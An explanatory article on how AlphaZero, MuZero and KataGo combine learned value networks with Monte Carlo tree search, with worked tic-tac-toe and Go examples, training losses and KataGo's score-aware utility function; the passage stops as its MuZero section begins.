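# Learned value networks combined with explicit search in AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

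## What are a terminal reward, a value network and a tree search?

AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo are programs that play board games better than the best humans. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero and MuZero, which play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). David Wu created KataGo, an open-source program that plays only Go. All three choose moves in broadly the same way. A neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters come from training, estimates who will win from a given position. A search procedure then explores possible continuations and combines the network's estimates for the positions along the way.

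People specified the goal, which is to win the game under the rules, but the value network learned through training to estimate how close an unfinished game is to being won. That estimate can be badly wrong in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games yet loses to human amateurs.

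### Reward, value and search in one position

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show the parts separately. Suppose it is X's turn here:

```
X . O
. O .
. . X
```

The terminal reward is the score of a finished game under the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) sets it at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. The game above is unfinished, so it has no terminal reward yet.

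The position does have a value, which is the result to expect with good play on both sides. X has five legal moves. The bottom-left corner wins, because it blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row, and O can block only one of them. After any of the other four moves, O takes that corner and wins immediately. The position is therefore worth +1 to X.

The words "with good play" matter because a position's value depends on how the players are assumed to continue. If X picks this one move at random and both sides play well afterwards, X wins one time in five and loses four times in five, so the expected result from the same board is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (-1) = -0.6.

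A value network is the part of a neural network that estimates this number without playing the game out. Silver and colleagues write this as v ≈ E[z | s], meaning that the output v approximates the expected final result z, given the position s. Some programs report a probability of winning, p, instead. In a game without draws, v = 2p - 1, so a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a value of +0.5.

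The paragraph about the five moves was a tree search done by hand. It followed X's moves, O's replies and X's answers, like the branches of a tree, until the games ended. Looking three moves ahead settles this position completely, so a program that could search that far would need no value network. A program that had to stop after one move would have five unfinished boards and need an estimate for each. If the network rated one of the four losing boards highest, the program would choose the move that led to it. Searching one more move would reveal O's winning reply, and the terminal reward of -1 would replace the network's estimate.

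AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo all use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which adds one position at a time to its tree and averages the estimated values of the positions below each move. A second output of the neural network, called the policy network, gives every legal move a probability before any search, so the search can concentrate on plausible moves.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19×19 grid cross. Black goes first. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes its stones. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

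A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone played into one eye has no liberties, while the group still has a liberty in the other, so the stone is removed. KataGo's rules page calls a group "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. Most living groups are less secure and depend on the owner answering threats correctly. Much of the skill in Go is judging whether a group is alive long before anyone plays the moves that would prove it.

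Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Go has several competing rule sets, of which the relevant one here is the Tromp-Taylor rules, written by John Tromp and Bill Taylor to be as short and exact as possible. University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* describes a slight variant as common among Go programmers and close to the Chinese rules. Tromp (2014), in *The game of Go*, states the complete rules in ten sentences.

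- **Area scoring.** A player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their own colour. An empty region that touches both colours counts for nobody.
- **Komi.** White receives a fixed bonus for moving second. Wang and colleagues used 6.5 points. If Black ends with 184 of the 361 points and White with 177, Black's lead of 7 beats the komi by half a point. The half also rules out ties.
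- **Superko.** No move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp allows this as a practical shortcut, but the core rules score the board as it stands. Uncaptured dead stones still count for their owner, and they prevent the opponent from scoring the empty area around them. A player who passes too early can therefore lose a game that human players would consider won. The matches of Wang and colleagues used slightly more lenient scoring, which first removed enemy stones from areas enclosed by pass-alive groups.

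### Why a search of Go has to stop early

In Go, Black can open on any of 361 points or pass, for a total of 362 options. Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2020), gives about 250 moves for a typical Go position and about 35 for a typical chess position. Those figures give roughly 1.5 million possible four-move sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

Wang and colleagues put the number of possible Go states at about 10^172, or roughly 3^361, the number of ways to make each of 361 points black, white or empty. Many of those arrangements could never occur, because they contain a group without liberties. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the legal ones and found about 2.1 × 10^170, a little over 1% of the total. Even checking only the legal positions, at 70 million a second, would take a computer around 10^155 years.

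A clever search can skip most of a game's positions. Researchers followed only the relevant lines of play in checkers, which has about 10^18 positions, and proved that perfect play ends in a draw. But in Go, skipping all but one in every trillion trillion positions would still leave about 10^146. So the search almost always has to stop before the game ends, and something has to supply a number for each position where it stops.

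### Hand-written and learned evaluations

For decades, chess programs scored positions with a formula that people wrote. Silver and colleagues describe the one in Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 computer chess championship. It turns a position into a list of features: which pieces each side has, where they stand, how freely they can move, how safe the king is, and whether the pawns support each other. Programmers set a weight for each feature, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the score is the weighted sum. If the formula counted only material, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook worth 5, a player who was a rook up and a pawn down would score +4.

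Such a formula gives misleading scores for some positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, a material count puts one side a queen ahead, even though the other side is about to recapture. Stockfish therefore runs an extra search to resolve pending captures before it applies the formula.

This approach worked poorly in Go. A useful formula must be both accurate and fast, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a slow one leaves time to look only about one move ahead. Counting material is of little use in Go because, in Plaat's account, strong players capture stones fairly rarely and compete mainly for territory. A stone can also affect the game until the end, far beyond the reach of any search. Nobody found a formula that measured territory accurately and quickly enough, and programs built on the chess model never got past amateur level.

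The first way around the problem was to do without an evaluation formula. Although a half-finished Go position is hard to score, it is easy to tell who has won a finished game. Programs using MCTS exploited this from 2006. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes the basic method, which is to place stones at random from the position in question until the board is full, record who won, and average the results over many repetitions. These programs were much stronger than earlier ones, but still much weaker than the top professionals.

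The second way was to learn the evaluation. AlphaZero's training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the gap between predicted and actual results in games that the program plays against itself. This worked even in chess, where the hand-written formulas were at their best. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. But AlphaZero has no list of features and weights that a person could look up. Stockfish's programmers could name the positions in which their formula was unreliable because they knew what they had put into it, whereas people have to discover a learned value network's unreliable positions by experiment.

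### From AlphaGo to KataGo and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to combine MCTS with both a policy network and a value network at the top level of Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, while AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from self-play alone. Later that year, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

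Two successors to AlphaZero, KataGo and MuZero, followed in 2019. KataGo kept AlphaZero's general approach but needed far less computation to train. MuZero learns its own model of how a game unfolds, whereas AlphaZero uses the game's written rules to look ahead. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (Shaheen, Badr and colleagues, 2025) credits the learned model with letting one method cover both board games and Atari video games.

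By 2026, programs have played Go at a superhuman level for ten years, and the leading AI laboratories have mostly turned to general-purpose language models. Work on the game programs continued for years after 2019. Researchers extended MuZero to games of chance and to continuous actions, and volunteers lent their computers to train ever stronger KataGo networks. Go players, including professionals, began using KataGo to practise and to analyse their games. Most of the experiments on adversarial attacks against these programs also use KataGo, because its code and networks are public.

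### Visits per move and superhuman strength

Those experiments measure the amount of search in visits. One visit is one step of tree search, which usually adds one position to the tree. With one visit per move, a program does not look ahead and chooses its move using only its policy network. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

Each doubling of KataGo's visits adds a similar amount to its Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues estimated how the strongest KataGo network of 2022 compared with human players at different numbers of visits. The best human player was rated 3845 at the time.

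| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 | 4500 | over 600 points above the best human |

They put the threshold for superhuman play at about 128 visits.

These figures are indirect estimates, since KataGo never played a rated match against the world's best. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and games between programs link ELF OpenGo to KataGo. Twenty games are a small sample, and the ratings could easily be off by a hundred points or more, but at 512 visits the margin is wide enough that an error of that size hardly matters.

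The chain also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. This is reasonable when all the opponents are trying to play good Go. "Superhuman" in this sense means only that a program would beat the best humans in ordinary games, not that it would beat an opponent that plays badly in general but has trained on that program's mistakes.

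## How does AlphaZero get from the result of a game to the choice of a move?

AlphaZero has two loops. In the inner loop, a tree search picks a move for a given position. In the outer loop, the program uses that search to play games against itself, and training adjusts the neural network to fit those games. The terminal reward enters the outer loop at the end of each self-play game, and the inner loop whenever the search looks far enough ahead to reach a finished game. Every other value in the search is an estimate from the network, or an average that includes such estimates.

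### One visit, from the root and back

AlphaZero took its search almost unchanged from AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set it out in full. The tree begins with the position on the board, called the root. For every legal move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores four numbers:

- P(s, a), the prior, which is the probability that the policy network gives the move
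- N(s, a), the number of visits that have gone through the move so far
- W(s, a), the sum of the values that those visits brought back
- Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), the average of those values

A visit (DeepMind's papers call it a simulation) starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position it follows the move with the highest score under this formula:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

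Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The formula is called PUCT, short for "predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Q is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. The search therefore eventually tries moves with a low prior, but it may take many visits to other moves first.

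An unvisited move has no average yet, so AlphaZero counts its Q as 0. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, which documents an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, describes this as the value of a draw. In DeepMind's own pseudocode, reproduced in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), values run from 0 to 1, so 0 means a certain loss and makes the search slower to try new moves. In the pseudocode, c also grows slightly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800.

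The walk ends when it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds the position and runs the neural network on it once. It removes illegal moves from the policy output and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a prior for each legal move. The network's value output is v, the estimated result.

If the walk reaches a finished game instead, it stops there, and the program applies the rules and uses the exact terminal reward in place of the network's value. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) confirms that AlphaZero did this and that MuZero, the program the paper introduces, does not. DeepMind's pseudocode leaves out the check for a finished game, but the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both include it.

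In Go, the search scores finished games by the Tromp-Taylor rules and cuts off any game that reaches 722 moves. Early in a game, it relies almost entirely on estimates. The exception is when the opponent has just passed. A pass in reply then ends the game, so the search gets the exact result from a single visit to that move.

Finally, the program carries the value back up the path to the root. For every move on the path, it adds 1 to N, adds the value to W, and recalculates Q. The value's sign flips at each level because one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, a position worth +0.3 to White adds +0.3 to W for the moves White chose and -0.3 for the moves Black chose.

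These averages give exact scores and estimates equal weight. In the tic-tac-toe position above, suppose that X tries one of the four losing moves and the network wrongly rates the resulting board at +0.6 for X. The search later finds O's winning reply, and each visit to that reply returns exactly -1. After nine such visits, the average for X's move is (0.6 - 9) / 10 = -0.84. The wrong estimate stays in the average, but its weight shrinks with each further visit.

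### Twelve visits to two moves

Suppose that the prior and the values favor different moves. There are only two legal moves, A and B, and the policy network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2. But every position that the search finds after A has a value of 0.1, and every position that it finds after B has a value of 0.5. Let c be 1.

Before the first visit, N(s) is 0, so both bonuses would be 0 and the moves would tie. The example therefore changes the formula to take the square root of one plus the number of visits so far, so that the prior determines the first choice. DeepMind's pseudocode has the same effect everywhere below the root, because a position's count there includes the visit that added it to the tree.

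On the sixth visit, for instance, A has five visits and B has none. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × √6 / 6 = 0.43, and B scores 0 + 0.2 × √6 / 1 = 0.49, so the search tries B.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | A |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 | A |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | A |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | B |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.76 | B |
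| 8 | 0.48 | 0.69 | B |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.63 | B |
| 11 | 0.54 | 0.61 | B |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.60 | B |

Once the search has tried B, the value of 0.5 replaces the assumed 0 and B's score rises sharply. After twelve visits, A has 5 and B has 7, so B leads despite A's higher prior. If the search continued to 800 visits, the number AlphaZero used in training, A would end with about 55 and B with about 745. If it had stopped after five, AlphaZero would have played A without having tried B.

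The search would switch to B just as quickly if the value of 0.5 were wrong, for example because B actually loses and the network overrates every position after it. It could switch back only if further visits reached finished games or positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

In a real search, the values change as the tree grows. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) shows one such search from a game against Stockfish, at intervals from a hundred visits to a million. The search explored pushing AlphaZero's c-pawn, but AlphaZero eventually pushed its d-pawn.

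### Choosing by visit counts

When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which is usually also the move with the highest average value. The two can differ when the search has visited a move only once or twice, because a single overoptimistic estimate can give that move the highest average. A move normally gets the most visits only if its average stays high as the search examines the opponent's replies. This rule matters for whether AlphaZero counts as maximising a utility function, because the program does not simply pick the move with the highest estimate.

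Without some randomness in self-play, the program would play much the same game over and over. AlphaGo Zero therefore chooses each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is the temperature. If A has 5 visits and B has 7, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 42% and 58%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 34% and 66%, and as the temperature approaches 0 the program always picks B. In DeepMind's pseudocode, AlphaZero picks the first 30 moves of a self-play game at random in this way and then always plays the most-visited move.

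### The training loop

Training starts with random parameters, so the first priors and values are meaningless. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move. It stores each position s with the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result of the game (z). It records z from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was. If White wins, z is +1 for positions where White was to move and -1 for positions where Black was.

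Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the stored data. For one position the loss is

l = (z - v)² - Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value, p(a) is its probability for move a, the sum runs over all moves, and θ stands for the network's parameters. (This c has nothing to do with the exploration constant.)

The value term, (z - v)², penalises errors in the predicted result. If the player to move went on to win, the term is 0.64 for an estimate of 0.2 and 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5. The policy term, -Σ π(a) log p(a), penalises differences between the network's probabilities and the visit shares. In the example above, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but their visit shares were 5/12 and 7/12, so the policy term is 1.03. Its minimum, 0.68, occurs when the probabilities match the visit shares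 exactly. The last term discourages very large parameters, which helps keep the network from memorising individual games.

Gradient descent changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 such steps, each based on 4,096 positions. New self-play games use the latest network, so better predictions lead to better searches, and those games provide the data for the next steps. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over self-play only after winning more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network.

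The program can resign games to save time, and the stored result z of a resigned game comes from the program's own estimate rather than from the rules. In the training runs studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the program could resign in 80% of self-play games once its expected score fell to 5% or less, and it played the other 20% to the end. AlphaGo Zero's developers used games without resignation to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the threshold to keep that rate below 5%.

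### Why training copies the search

The policy term trains the network to imitate the search, which helps only if the search usually chooses better moves than the policy network alone. In their AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues gave the fully trained network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Search raised the network from slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144) to over 300 points above AlphaGo Master (4,858), which had beaten top professionals 60-0 online.

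The policy network computes its move probabilities from a single position, whereas the search's visit counts also depend on the values of hundreds of later positions and on the exact scores of any finished games among them. Training the network to match the visit counts brings its probabilities closer to the search's results. The next search then starts from better priors and spends fewer visits on bad moves.

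There is also a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that AlphaZero's visit shares track the move probabilities that maximise the average estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate, which is why A's share in the example falls from 42% after twelve visits to about 7% after 800. At the exact solution, all moves have the same PUCT score. In the example, the scores are already nearly equal after twelve visits, when A would score 0.58 and B 0.59.

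The visit shares can be a poor approximation when there are few visits. After five visits in the example, A has 100% and B has none. Training on those shares would lower B's prior further, even though B leads to positions with higher values. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) recounts that the 2020 paper suggested using the exact solution instead of the visit shares and argued that it was better when visits were few.

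AlphaZero reduces this danger by adding random noise to the priors at the root during self-play. In AlphaGo Zero, each prior at the root is 75% the network's probability and 25% noise. If the noise for A and B were 0.4 and 0.6, their priors would change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, and the search would first try B on the third visit instead of the sixth. The search could still abandon B if it turned out badly.

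The theoretical result also takes the estimated values as given. The search improves on the policy network as measured by those estimates, but whether it finds better moves in the actual game depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### How results spread back from the end of the game

Every position in a game gets the same z, so even opening positions have a training target as soon as the game ends. Early in training, that target gives the network almost no information about openings, because both sides play more or less at random and the winner depends on hundreds of later moves that have little to do with the opening. Similar opening positions lead to wins about as often as losses, so the best prediction is close to 0. Near the end of a game, few random moves remain and the position largely determines who wins, so the value network can learn to judge these positions first.

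Better estimates of late positions then improve the search a few moves earlier. Once the program plays that stage well, the results of its games depend less on luck and more on the position where the stage began, so the network can learn to judge slightly earlier positions too. As this repeats, the network learns from the final results to judge positions closer and closer to the opening.

The tic-tac-toe position shows one step of this. Suppose the program still picks X's next move at random but already plays well after it. The stored results for this board then average -0.6, as worked out earlier, and the value network learns to predict that average. It also learns that the board with X in the bottom-left corner is worth +1 and that the boards after X's other four moves are worth -1. A search from the original board then needs to look only one move ahead to find the corner. X starts winning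 every game from here, the stored results become +1, and the network's estimate rises from -0.6 towards +1. The estimates for boards one move earlier can then improve in the same way.

Observations from training roughly fit this account. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero played mainly to capture stones, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, influence and territory. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's value network in chess with concepts that people use. Early in training, the network's estimates mostly followed material, and king safety and mobility became important much later. These are correlations, and neither study was designed to measure how results spread backwards.

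### What the value network learns to predict

In the tic-tac-toe example, the target changed from -0.6 to +1 only because X's play changed. The value network therefore learns to predict the result of a game between players like the current program, not the result of perfect play. Nobody could supply the result of perfect play as a training target for Go, because the game is too large to solve.

If the program reaches very similar positions ten times, wins six of the games and loses four, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2. The value term of the loss therefore trains the network towards +0.2, even if a perfect player would win from there every time.

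The value network learns from the results of games in which AlphaZero used 800 visits before each move, so it predicts how positions turn out under play that is stronger than the policy network's choices alone. These games also differ slightly from the current program's best play. AlphaGo Zero trained on its most recent 500,000 games, many of them played by earlier versions, and the random choices in the opening stages include some moves that the program would never play in a match.

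The gap between this target and perfect play matters most when both sides share a weakness. Suppose a type of group in Go looks safe, but an unusual attack would capture it. If the program never finds the attack when it plays as the attacker, the group survives in game after game, and the network learns to evaluate it as safe. The training loss doesn't reveal the mistake, because the prediction matches the results.

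Self-play does remove many such mistakes. Once the program finds the attack by chance, it starts losing games with that kind of group, and the training targets change. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that self-play tends to find easy exploits on its own. But a real training run covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions and can take a long time to find even well-known tactics. AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders only late in training, although these simple chasing sequences, which can run right across the board, are among the first things human players learn.

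A network trained on its own games can still give useful estimates for other players' games. The AlphaGo Zero paper compares its self-play network with one of the same design trained on human amateur games, testing both on records of professional games. The self-play network was worse at predicting the professionals' moves (49.0% correct against 54.3%) but better at predicting who won, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, on a scale where calling every game even would score 0.25. (These figures come from the paper's data table; a sentence in the manuscript's main text reverses the comparison for predicting winners.) Because professionals also try to play well, this does not test the estimates on positions that neither they nor the program would normally reach.

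### The original results

DeepMind reported the first AlphaZero results in December 2017. The company trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate self-play games and another 64 to train the networks. Training used 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero needed four hours of training to overtake the chess program Stockfish, less than two to overtake the champion shogi program Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

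The team then ran 100-game matches at one minute per move. A year later it published longer tests, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game and opponent | 2017 match (100 games) | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

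The chess and shogi comparisons are not exact, because the programs ran on different kinds of hardware. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero and Stockfish each had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four AI chips, which Stockfish could not have used. In later tests, however, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

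## What do KataGo and MuZero write down, and what do they learn?

KataGo and MuZero both keep AlphaZero's cycle of search, self-play and training, but they differ in how much is written by hand and how much is learned. David Wu wrote more into KataGo than DeepMind wrote into AlphaZero, including a preference for larger wins and some basic facts about Go. DeepMind wrote less into MuZero, whose search looks ahead using a learned model instead of the game's rules.

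### KataGo's utility function

AlphaZero's terminal reward is the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 50 points, whereas KataGo prefers the larger win. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the utility that KataGo's search maximises as a function of the final margin x:

u(x) = sign(x) + c_score × (2/π) × arctan((x - x₀) / b)

The margin x is the program's points minus its opponent's, including komi, so sign(x) is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. The second term rewards points through an arctangent, which rises steeply near zero and flattens out on both sides. The factor 2/π keeps the arctangent between -1 and +1. The board width b is 19 in a full-sized game. The weight c_score was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that, so from then on the second term could add or subtract at most 0.4.

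The remaining symbol, x₀, sets the centre of the curve. At the start of each search, KataGo sets it to the final margin that the network predicts for the position on the board. With c_score at 0.4, the formula gives these utilities for an even game and for one in which KataGo expects to win by 30 points:

| Final margin | Utility if x₀ = 0 | Utility if x₀ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss by 0.5 | -1.007 | -1.258 |
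| Win by 0.5 | 1.007 | 0.746 |
| Win by 30 | 1.256 | 1.000 |
| Win by 35 | 1.273 | 1.066 |

In both columns, any win is worth at least 2 more than any loss. The moving centre changes the value of extra points. Going from a 30-point win to a 35-point win adds only 0.017 if the curve is centred on zero, but 0.066 if it is centred on 30. Without the moving centre, KataGo would gain little by playing accurately for points once it was far ahead or behind. Wu added the margin term to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones.

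The flattening discourages gambling on unlikely large gains. Suppose the predicted margin is 0 and KataGo can choose between a certain gain of 5 points and a 10% chance of gaining 50, with no effect on who wins. Both options gain 5 points on average, but the certain gain adds 0.066 to the utility and the gamble adds 0.031.

The search has to estimate both terms before the game ends. The expected value of the first term is 2p - 1, where p is the network's estimate of the probability of winning. For the second, the score term, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final margin. The search treats the margin as normally distributed and averages the score term over that distribution, using a table of precomputed values.

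KataGo can therefore trade a little of its chance of winning for points. Near the centre of the curve, one certain extra point adds about 0.013 to the utility and one percentage point of winning probability adds 0.02, so the search would trade up to about 0.7 percentage points for that extra point. Uncertainty about the final score reduces the utility of an extra point. With a standard deviation of 19 points, the search would trade only up to about 0.4 percentage points for it.

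In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer, Wu, posting as lightvector, calls the quantity KataGo is designed to maximise "utility". The formula for utility is explicit, but one of its inputs, x₀, is predicted by the network. The utility KataGo assigns to a finished board therefore depends partly on a learned prediction, even though KataGo can count that board exactly.

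### What a user can change

Anyone who runs KataGo can adjust most of its written part in the example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*. The win-or-loss term has a default weight of 1.0. The margin has two terms, one with a fixed centre and a weight of 0.10, and one with a moving centre and a weight of 0.30, which add up to the 0.4 used in training. Setting both margin weights to 0 leaves only the result, as in AlphaZero. Setting the win-or-loss weight to 0 instead would make the program play only for points.

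Users can also choose the rules, the komi, the number of visits (500 in the example file) and what fraction of a win a draw counts as. One setting makes KataGo play as if it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent, which changes how safely or aggressively it plays. By default, KataGo never treats its own pass as ending the game, even if passing would win under Tromp-Taylor rules, because Go servers may score the board differently.

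Another option steers KataGo away from a particular corner opening whose value some networks misjudge. This hand-written patch keeps the program out of those positions but does not correct the networks' estimates of them.

None of these settings changes the network's parameters. If a user sets the margin weights to 0, the written objective that the search maximises changes immediately, but without more training the value network still predicts the results of games in which both sides also played for points.

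### Rules and komi as network inputs

Almost all earlier Go programs modelled on AlphaZero worked with a single board size and rule set. KataGo's network receives the rules as inputs, along with the position. Ten of its input numbers describe the game as a whole, including the komi, the rule against repeating positions and whether players may capture their own stones.

The komi has to be an input because it can reverse the result. If Black leads by 7 points on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. Without the komi as an input, a value network would be trained on the same board with opposite results and could learn only an average.

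The network can learn what these inputs mean only if training varies them. In KataGo's self-play, the komi usually came from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10, so training included some extreme values. Board sizes ranged from 9×9 to 19×19, and 5% of games were handicap games, in which Black got up to three free moves.

Some of this training carries over to games the network has never played. KataGo's methods page describes a 2020 network that was trained only on boards up to 19×19 but appears to play at a high level on boards more than 30 points wide. However, some older networks do not support some of the rule options, according to the documentation for KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, the interface that lets other software send it positions. A programmer can add a new rule to the search in a few lines of code, but the value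 network needs relevant training to evaluate positions under it.

The inputs also include some Go knowledge. Ordinary code works out which groups have only one, two or three liberties, which stones a ladder would capture, and which areas are pass-alive. KataGo's network therefore doesn't have to discover ladders through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero's did. Wu trained a version without these features and two small optimisations for the end of the game, and it took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

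### Learning who owns each point

If Black loses a game of Go because a corner group died, the result alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. Training takes many games to separate that mistake from everything else on the board.

KataGo therefore also trains its network on auxiliary targets, which are extra quantities to predict alongside the result and the move. One is ownership: for every point on the board, the network predicts which player will own it at the end. The ownership loss is

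-w × Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where the sum runs over all points l and both players p. The label o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction is ô. Suppose the network gives Black a 90% chance of owning each point in the corner. If White ends up with the corner, each of those points contributes 2.30 to the sum, compared with 0.11 if the network had been right. The error shows up where the misjudgment was. The weight w is 1.5/b², so the average loss over all the points counts as much as the loss for the game's result, which has a weight of 1.5.

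Two more losses train the network to predict the final margin. One rewards it for giving a high probability to the exact margin, and the other penalises it more the further its predictions are from that margin. The final score and ownership exist only if the game is played to the end, so KataGo never resigns in self-play. Once one side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo finishes the game with fewer visits per move.

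Wu removed six components from KataGo one at a time. Removing the ownership and score targets slowed training the most, so that it took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Multiplying the factors for all six components gives a combined speedup of about 9. Wu suspects that this is too low, because the test runs lasted only about two days and several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs stopped. KataGo's full training run took about 1.4 GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip used for training), compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo.

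Wang and colleagues say the extra outputs, such as ownership and the opponent's next move, are used only to speed up training. The score prediction is also part of the utility that the search maximises, so an error in the predicted margin can change KataGo's move even when its estimate of who will win is correct.

### Faster games and self-reported errors

Wu also changed how KataGo searches during self-play. Training the value network requires many finished games, since each provides only one result, while training the policy network requires searches long enough to improve on its first choice. To balance the two, KataGo runs a long search on a quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest. In the main run, the limits started at 600 and 100 positions and rose to 1,000 and 200 after two days. Only the turns with long searches supply training positions, but most moves in the games that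 train the value network come from much shorter searches than AlphaZero's 800 visits.

Since 2021, KataGo's network has also estimated its own errors. It predicts how far its current evaluation will be from the average of the search's values over roughly the next six turns. The search gives less weight to positions with a large predicted error. According to KataGo's methods page, the predicted error is low in calm positions and rises sharply when fights break out. Together with a change to the exploration constant, this weighting made the program about 75 Elo points stronger.

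The training target for this error comes from later searches, not from the correct value of the position. If the network wrongly evaluates a group as safe and the searches over the next few turns make the same mistake, the measured error is small, and the network learns to predict a small error for similar positions.

KataGo also corrects the network's errors during a single search. It groups the positions in the tree by their last two moves and the pattern of stones around the last move, and measures how far the network's estimates for each group differ from the results of searching further. Suppose the network gives one position a value of 0.5, but the positions after it average 0.1, so the observed error is 0.4. If the same local pattern appears elsewhere in the tree with an estimate of 0.6, KataGo subtracts 35% of that error and records 0.46. This raised its strength by 30 to 60 Elo points.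 The correction doesn't change the network.

### MuZero's three functions

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, which programmers can write in a short piece of code for Go. In many other settings, nobody has such a program, and MuZero learns a replacement for it.

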